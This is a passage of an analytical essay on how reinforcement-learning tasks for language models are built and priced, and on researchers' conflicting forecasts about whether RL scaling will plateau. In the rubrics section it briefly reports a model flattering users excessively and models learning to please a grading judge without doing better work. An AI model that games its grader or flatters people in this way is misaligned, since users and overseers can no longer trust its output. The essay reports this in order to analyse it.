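The founders of Mechanize, another supplier, argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) that developers should pay more per task. They assume 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens. The compute for each task then comes to $480, or $2,400 if a developer uses the task in five training runs. They argue that a developer who spent only $100 on a task would waste that compute on a poor task. They expected developers to pay a few thousand dollars per task within about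 a year.

The estimate depends on the length of attempts. With 100,000 tokens per attempt, then considered typical, the lifetime cost is only $480. The estimate also uses the price to customers, which is higher than the cost of running the model. A high compute cost is a good reason to make sure that a task works, but it doesn't follow that the task should cost as much as the compute, because an excellent task could be cheap to write.

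### Making tasks automatically

Coding has the best-developed methods for producing tasks without writing each one by hand. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to software) from GitHub. It kept changes that programmers had accepted and that came with tests. A language model worked out how to install each program, and the project then ran the tests before and after each change. To qualify, a change had to make at least one failing test pass without breaking any others. This left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the pull requests.

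Another project, SWE-smith, adds bugs to working software. For example, a language model inserts a subtle error, or a program removes a loop. If an existing test then fails, fixing the bug becomes a task. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, so large training runs already use automatically produced tasks.

These methods work because programmers had already written the tests. There is no public archive of comparable checks for expense claims or travel bookings. When XLANG Lab asked a language model to propose computer tasks, the model produced unrealistic documents, combined unrelated steps, and overlooked valid solutions that the check should accept. The team used the model's proposals only for ideas.

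Even many working tasks may teach a model little if they are too similar. The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on the environment problem in agent training* gives the example of repairing cloud software. If every environment has exactly one broken part, the model won't learn to deal with several services that depend on one another and fail in different ways.

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) proposes drawing varied and demanding tasks from existing software. In what it calls replication training, a model receives a detailed specification of a program and has to write one that behaves exactly like it. The original program defines the correct behaviour, so nobody has to decide separately what counts as a good result. The tasks could start with small encryption tools and move on to websites, professional software and games. Patel notes that the replicas could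 also serve as environments for computer use. However, thorough tests would take a lot of engineering, and programmers are seldom asked for an exact copy.

### Rubrics where no exact check exists

Developers can't check a medical answer or a business plan by running a test program, but they can write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and have a language model score each attempt against it. For example, a rubric might give 4 points for recognising an emergency, 3 for advising the patient to call an ambulance, 2 for asking about medicines and 1 for clear language. An answer that does everything except ask about medicines would score 8 out of 10. Like the partial credit that helped in the Manufactoria experiment, these partial scores let a model learn from attempts that aren't fully correct.

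Patel and Kourabi report that OpenAI used rubrics and model judges in training its reasoning models to handle safety questions and in some of the training of Deep Research, its research agent. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write the rubrics for HealthBench, a medical test. People still write most rubrics, though some companies are trying to have models write them.

Models have improved at work that can't be checked exactly. On GDPval, experts compare models' work with professionals' work across 44 occupations. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in about 71% of comparisons, and GPT-5.4 in 83%. OpenAI hasn't shown how much of the improvement came from rubric-based training.

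A model can also learn to please the judge without doing better work. In 2025 GPT-4o became excessively flattering, which Patel and Kourabi attribute partly to training on users' preferences. Grading with a detailed rubric leaves less room for this than grading on a general impression, but a rubric can only reward what its writers thought to include.

### More tasks or more expertise

Barnett and colleagues think that a very large increase in varied tasks would produce general ability, as scaling up pretraining did for GPT-3. They start from DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes per problem, a person would need about six years of continuous work to do them all. A run with a thousand times as much RL compute would need about 6,000 years of tasks if developers reused tasks and sampled attempts as DeepSeek did. They round this to 10,000 years, roughly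 the human effort that went into a product such as Windows Server 2008.

If the tasks were as long as those in OSWorld 2.0, 10,000 years would be about 55 million tasks. Writing them individually would cost between $11 billion and $110 billion at the prices above. If each task took a month of working time (160 hours), about 550,000 would be enough, but each would be harder to build and more expensive to attempt. The plan is therefore realistic only if developers can generate most of the tasks automatically or make them very long.

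Two months later the same three founders argued against mass-produced tasks and for full-time experts. The two positions are compatible if replication training produces good tasks, but that is a much harder goal than producing more tasks. Barnett and colleagues doubt that replication training would fully automate work even if it met that goal, because a model that copies software well won't necessarily be good at management or open-ended planning.

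Patel is more sceptical that skills will carry over. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argues that AI has advanced mainly because developers collected more and better data, while models have hardly become more efficient at learning from it. He estimates that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and rubrics and explain their reasoning. Data companies advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. By contrast, an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

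By Patel's count, a person encounters about 200 million words before adulthood, while the largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as much. Making models larger would close little of this gap. Pretraining loss has separate terms for model size and data, as in the chess experiment, so even an infinitely large model would remove only the size term. With the standard exponents for language, making a model infinitely large would cut the data it needs for the same loss by a factor of about 8.5, if its size and data were balanced to begin with.

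This calculation is about pretraining, so it is weak evidence of how many tasks RL needs. Patel also accepts that inefficient learning may not matter for common work, since developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of uses. Inefficient learning is a more serious problem for rare or changing work, where nobody can prepare enough examples in advance.

Chetan Rane of Scale AI takes a position between the two. He told Kantrowitz there is proof of some generalisation from RL, but that it has "fundamental limitations". More than half of Scale's training work involved RL by February 2026, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale sells environments, so it benefits if each new skill needs its own environment, while Mechanize benefits if developers believe that a huge number of environments will produce general ability. Measured transfer between subjects has been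 mixed, which fits Rane's view better than either extreme.

Developers usually buy tasks together with the work of the experts who write and grade them, so it is hard to tell whether the gains come from the number of tasks or from the experts. Some evidence suggests that careful selection matters more than the number of tasks. According to Patel and Kourabi, Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of RL for Qwen-3 and saw clear gains. The questions had to be new to the model, varied, and difficult but not impossible. However, a later stage covered more than 20 subjects with an undisclosed number of examples.

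People who are not leading experts can also write good tasks. A small group of trained annotators, who learned unfamiliar software from tutorials and documentation, wrote about 90% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. Interviews with professionals produced good tasks but were too expensive to use widely. However, these tasks were written as realistic tests, and training on such tasks might still give smaller gains than training on tasks written by professionals.

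Judging by the coding projects, expertise matters most in defining success. Once programmers had written tests, other people could cheaply produce thousands of tasks from them. In medicine or law, experts still have to write down what a good result looks like before others can produce tasks this way. The supply of tasks will therefore grow quickly in fields that already have reliable checks, and in other fields only as fast as experts can write those checks.

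### Work that nobody can replay

Some work can't provide this kind of practice even with expert help. Patel's examples include building a business, trading profitably and winning an election. Nobody can rerun an election, and the results of such work may take months or years to arrive. In science, a model that controls the temperature of a furnace can get quick feedback, but many biology experiments take a long time.

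Patel doubts that training on shorter tasks will prepare models for such work, partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, remarked that models can do worse on long contexts when they were trained on short ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Developers can test part of this question with replicas of ordinary software, by training models on tasks that take minutes and measuring the results on tasks that take hours.

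## What researchers and forecasters judge, and how much it counts as evidence

People who train large models have seen results their companies don't publish, so their opinions may fill some gaps in the public evidence. In September 2026 Patel interviewed three of them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the human-feedback training behind ChatGPT, is chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Beren Millidge is chief technology officer of Zyphra, and Charlie O'Neill heads model training at Baseten. Patel chose them partly because their companies are fairly open, so they can speak on the record.

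He subtitled the conversation "We're nowhere near the ceiling" without naming a speaker or specifying which ceiling. The line could mean that current training runs are still improving, that better base models would raise the limit, or just that AI has a long way to go. It isn't much use as evidence without the speakers' reasons and doubts.

### What could stop progress

Patel asked what technical problem would best explain a world without superintelligent AI in 2036. Millidge's answer was weak generalisation, meaning that models might become extremely good at everything developers put into a benchmark or an environment but still fail at real work. He thinks this is unlikely, because he already sees RL generalising in practice.

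Schulman agreed with Millidge's answer and added that work gets stuck wherever the model judges badly or can't check itself. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times more productive. If it did 90% of a project instantly and a person did the rest at the usual speed, the project would go only ten times faster. Schulman has also noticed that each new model amazes people, then starts to feel dumb after a month or so. He thinks this cycle may repeat more often than people expect.

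O'Neill's doubt is about the method itself. He asked how far transformers trained with RL are from the best learner that could run on a chip. When returns from pretraining diminished, RL started a new curve of improvement, which will have diminishing returns too. If the next step needs another discovery of that kind, he isn't sure language models trained in RL environments could make it, so progress could flatten out.

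Patel found it hard to believe that progress would stop just short of human ability in research. He compared AI to chess programs, whose ratings rose steadily for decades while their results against human experts changed abruptly. Under the standard rating formula, a program's expected score rises from 9% to 91% as its rating goes from 400 points below its opponent's to 400 points above. Millidge agreed that AI would similarly overtake human researchers unless progress levelled off first, and he thinks regulation is a more likely obstacle than any technical one.

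According to 张, Millidge said that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually saturates, which is why developers go back and train new base models. This agrees with the ScaleRL curves, but it concerns only how much a single training run can improve a model, so it is compatible with optimism about the field.

### Why RL did better than expected

The three also tried to explain why RL had worked better than most of the industry expected a year earlier. Millidge attributes much of this to mid-training. He says training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning data takes a model about 80% of the way to its final state, and RL then refines it. If so, further improvement may depend as much on that data as on RL compute. But the 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what he measured.

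He also thinks RL has a cleaner signal than imitation, because a model that imitates a worked solution has to match every token, including many that don't matter. Ord makes a similar point in one of the caveats to his own information argument.

O'Neill thinks the smooth curves hide sudden jumps. A model's success rate on one task may rise abruptly from 0.5% to 90%, but the average over dozens of tasks looks like steady progress. He adds that skills learned on shorter tasks carry over to longer ones.

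Suppose, for example, that a model starts at 0.5% on each of 100 tasks, and five tasks jump to 90% in every thousand training steps. The average rises in a straight line, by about 4.5 points per thousand steps, until the last tasks jump at step 20,000, and then it stays flat. A developer who saw only the average at step 15,000 could not forecast that plateau. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the curve would probably bend before it flattened, but a developer who could see the results for each task would still know much more than one who saw only the average.

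Schulman is cautious about predicting any of this. He thinks the most important advances have come from kinds of generalisation that nobody had good reason to expect, including the spread of skills from checkable tasks to less checkable ones. He recalled that in OpenAI's early days, well-informed people wrongly suspected that predicting the next token would never produce intelligence. They reasoned, sensibly, that the interesting parts of language make up such a small share of the prediction error that noise would drown them out.

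The three then gave rapid forecasts, counted here from September 2026:

| Milestone | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI office worker that can carry out complex month-long projects with other people | About 1 year, with uneven abilities | 3 years | About 1 year with good software interfaces, 2 through a browser |
| AI researchers become ten times as productive | 2 years | 2 years | 5 to 10 years |
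| AI surpasses the best human experts at all cognitive work | 3 to 4 years | About 5 years | 5 to 10 years |

According to the opening, all three found two years credible for the second milestone, but the detailed account gives O'Neill's answer as five to ten years. He thinks the bottleneck is his own ability to absorb results and choose the next experiment. None of these forecasts is specifically about RL, so they could come true because of a new learning method or fail because of a shortage of computing power.

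### Researchers who think the main ideas already exist

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, made the boldest claim of this kind in Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) McGrew thinks the fundamental concepts are transformers, large-scale pretraining and reasoning, along with steadily better handling of images and other media, and he expects that people looking back from 2035 won't find another.

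He bases this on OpenAI's experience since 2020. When it had just trained GPT-3, he says, the way forward was already fairly obvious to the people there. They planned to scale up pretraining and add other media, which would eventually let a model use a computer, and they were starting to experiment with inference compute. The next five years took a lot of difficult work, but mostly on ideas they already had.

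McGrew doesn't expect progress on reasoning to stay fast, though. A new technique comes with what he calls an overhang of unused compute, data and efficiency improvements. For example, o1-preview couldn't use tools during its chain of thought, while o3 could. The team had wanted this feature while training o1, but building and releasing it took six months. He expects later steps to be less obvious and progress to slow as developers use up the overhang. Ord reached a similar conclusion from compute costs alone.

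The weakest part of McGrew's case is his view that intelligence carries over easily between subjects, so that work on mathematics also improves legal reasoning. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, mathematics training improved some other skills and made others worse.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, from 2025, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic argued that existing algorithms could automate office work if developers had enough of the right data. This claim needs less transfer, because it could be true even if every job needed its own training. It is a claim about task headroom, since it depends on the cost of tasks and on whether anyone can write reliable checks for them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and was among the people McGrew remembers studying GPT-3's results, has also committed heavily to scaling up RL.

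### Researchers who expect to need new ideas

Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, saw the same GPT-3 results and has come to a different view. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as calling 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and saying that the field has now returned to an age of research with much bigger computers.

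Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what models can do. He finds it puzzling that they do so well on tests and so badly in practice, and suspects that RL or poor choices of training data may be responsible. He also thinks RL produces relatively little learning for the compute it uses. So he expects known methods to bring further gains but thinks something important will still be missing. He hasn't said what, so this part of his view is hard to assess.

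Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, thinks AGI is still about a decade away, a forecast Zvi discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. That forecast is compatible with large gains from existing methods every year until then. One of Karpathy's complaints about RL is that it also reinforces the mistaken steps in a successful attempt, and a better way of assigning credit would help.

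Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, objects to the architecture of language models and doesn't believe that scaling them will lead to human-level AI. According to the publication Transformer, his alternative compresses what it observes into an abstract description and predicts how that description will change, instead of predicting every word or pixel. A second system would act and learn from the consequences. A robot using one of Meta's models of this type moved objects it had never seen before. So far, such systems can plan only fairly short, specific tasks, so researchers can't compare them directly with language models on long office work.

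### Critics who want more learning from experience

Richard Sutton is also a critic of current language models, but he is not a sceptic about RL. He and Andrew Barto developed much of its theory. In the 1980s they described temporal difference learning, in which an agent revises its expectations after each step without waiting for the final result. On Sequoia Capital's *Training Data* podcast, Sutton and his colleague Khurram Javed discussed why AI models stop learning and how to get them learning again.

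David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, shares Sutton's goal of building systems that keep learning from what they do. He and Lasse Espeholt of Ineffable Intelligence described their planned "superlearner" on the same podcast. If Sutton and Silver are right, today's language models may be missing most of what RL can offer, but gains from such continual learning wouldn't count as further improvement from known methods.

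More experience doesn't guarantee efficient learning either. Transformer compares a teenager's 50 hours of supervised driving with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have driven. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the teenager would have driven 1,500 miles, less than a hundred-thousandth of Waymo's total. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because the teenager had already spent years learning to see and move, and Waymo kept adding miles after its cars could drive. It still shows that a system that learns from experience can need enormous amounts of it.

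### Changes of view in 2026

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says he has argued for about a year and a half that missing learning abilities make models less productive, and he still thinks so. But he has become much more optimistic about the overall pace of AI, and now expects superintelligence by 2030 because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. This is weak evidence about how much further known RL methods can improve models, because his forecast and his complaint about current models would both be right if AI systems doing research discovered a better way to learn.

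Employees of the largest developers have changed their expectations too. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) accepts that thousands of agents now do fairly productive work inside these companies. But he thinks San Francisco's competitive AI culture leads people to conclude too much from this, because many employees were already anxious about rapid progress. He recalls warnings from 2023 and 2024 about risks that didn't arrive when predicted.

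In June 2025 SemiAnalysis argued that scaling up RL was the critical path to better models, and in January 2026 its analysts Kourabi and Patel wrote that major gains from RL compute had confirmed this. The gains were real, but public evidence isn't enough to attribute them to RL compute alone, and the analysts were judging their own prediction.

### Forecasts and results

A forecast with a number and a date is easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, found that its median expert had underestimated recent benchmark results. For LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, the median forecast was 14%, and the best result was 33%. The institute cautions that differences between problem sets make the comparison inexact. Even so, a result more than twice the forecast is a reason to distrust low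 estimates of how much training can raise test scores.

Forecasts about real work, by contrast, have overestimated progress. By Naam's comparison, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than prominent forecasts implied, including the original *AI 2027* scenario and extrapolations from METR's benchmark. The fact that experts underestimated progress on a programming test therefore doesn't justify raising every forecast.

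Whether a forecast came true can depend on the measure. In *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, published in October 2025, Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic said that the company saw no slowdown and that he expected agents to be able to work for a full day in 2026 or 2027. His forecast has already come true by the benchmark extrapolation for GPT-6 Astra, but not by the results on OpenAI's own research tasks. Schrittwieser would have to specify the kind of work and the success rate to settle the matter.

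Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, because his calculations imply that RL will soon become too expensive to scale up at its earlier pace. Benchmark results up to late 2026 can't refute that forecast. A possible test would use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which has risen by 14 to 15 points a year. A rise of less than ten points in 2027 would be a clear slowdown. It would support Ord's forecast but not necessarily his explanation, since a shortage of good tasks could also slow progress.

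### How to weigh these judgements

The best reason to listen to insiders is that they have access to unpublished training curves. They can see whether a run is flattening, which tasks are still improving and how many expensive experiments failed. McGrew argues that by 2025 outsiders could no longer see most of the new refinements to reasoning. That also weakens his own later forecasts, since he had already left OpenAI. Access doesn't produce agreement either, since McGrew, Amodei and Sutskever all saw GPT-3's results when they were new and now disagree about whether the field needs new ideas.

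A record of scored forecasts would help show whose judgement to trust, but one success is weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to events that happen, and another gives them 60%. One such event raises the odds that the first forecaster is the better guide by a factor of only 1.3, while ten independent events raise them by a factor of about 18. AI forecasts are rarely independent, because one strong new model can raise scores on ten benchmarks at once. None of the well-known researchers discussed here has published enough comparable forecasts about RL to establish such a record.

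Until there are better records, a stated mechanism is valuable evidence because other people can test it. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, for example, thinks RL generalises only to a limited extent. Kantrowitz infers that models should diverge as companies train on different tasks, with one becoming very good at accounting and another at booking concert tickets. Rane says he already sees more divergence than a year earlier. Researchers could test this by comparing models on tasks that only one developer had trained for, but they would have to allow for companies copying one another. Schulman complains that openly released models all write like Claude because so many of them learned from its outputs.

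A plausible argument about a mechanism can still be wrong, as the early doubts about next-token prediction were. Explanations of why RL worked so well deserve particular caution, because the three researchers offered them after they knew the result. Millidge's account would be more credible if he used it to correctly predict how much RL would add after a particular amount of mid-training.

People on both sides have a financial reason to exaggerate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's estimate of its research acceleration and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. LeCun, Sutskever and Silver have all left large AI developers for new companies, whose investors need the current approach to fall short in some way. Claims that go against the speaker's financial interest, such as Millidge's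 remark that repeated training on one base model saturates, therefore deserve more weight, though having a financial interest doesn't make any of these people wrong.

Agreement between experts can also be weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers who read the same benchmark charts and talk to the same people may be repeating the same evidence. Patel introduced his three guests as friends, and several of the other positions described here became widely known through his podcast. The different reasons for doubt that Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill give are more informative than three statements from people who all say they see no slowdown.

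Naam argues that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger before the process could sustain itself. He handles his uncertainty well. He gives the calculation, so readers can see his inputs and dispute them, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

### A ceiling claim that could fail

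"We're nowhere near the ceiling" would become useful evidence if someone said which ceiling they meant and what result would prove them wrong. Suppose a developer's current RL run scores 50% on 1,000 office tasks that the model hasn't trained on. An optimist could make this claim:

*With the same base model, recipe, training tasks and limit on answer length, four times as much RL compute will raise the score to at least 60%. I give this a probability of 80%.*

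The score will reach 60% if progress is log-linear and each doubling of compute adds five points, but it will get no higher than 53% if the run is on a sigmoid with that ceiling. The gap is much larger than the two-point margin of error in the ScaleRL study, so the result should distinguish between the two predictions. Keeping the limit on answer length fixed prevents the developer from passing the test just by letting the model think for longer.

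Suppose a sceptic gives the same claim a probability of 10%. A common way to score both forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0:

| Result after four times the compute | Optimist's penalty | Sceptic's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or higher | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Below 60% | 0.64 | 0.01 |

This tests only how much further the score can rise within a single run. If the score stopped at 53%, a larger base model or a new set of tasks might still raise it to 70%, and the optimist would have to forecast that separately. The developer could give both forecasts to an outside evaluator before the run and publish the two scores afterwards, without revealing its training recipe.
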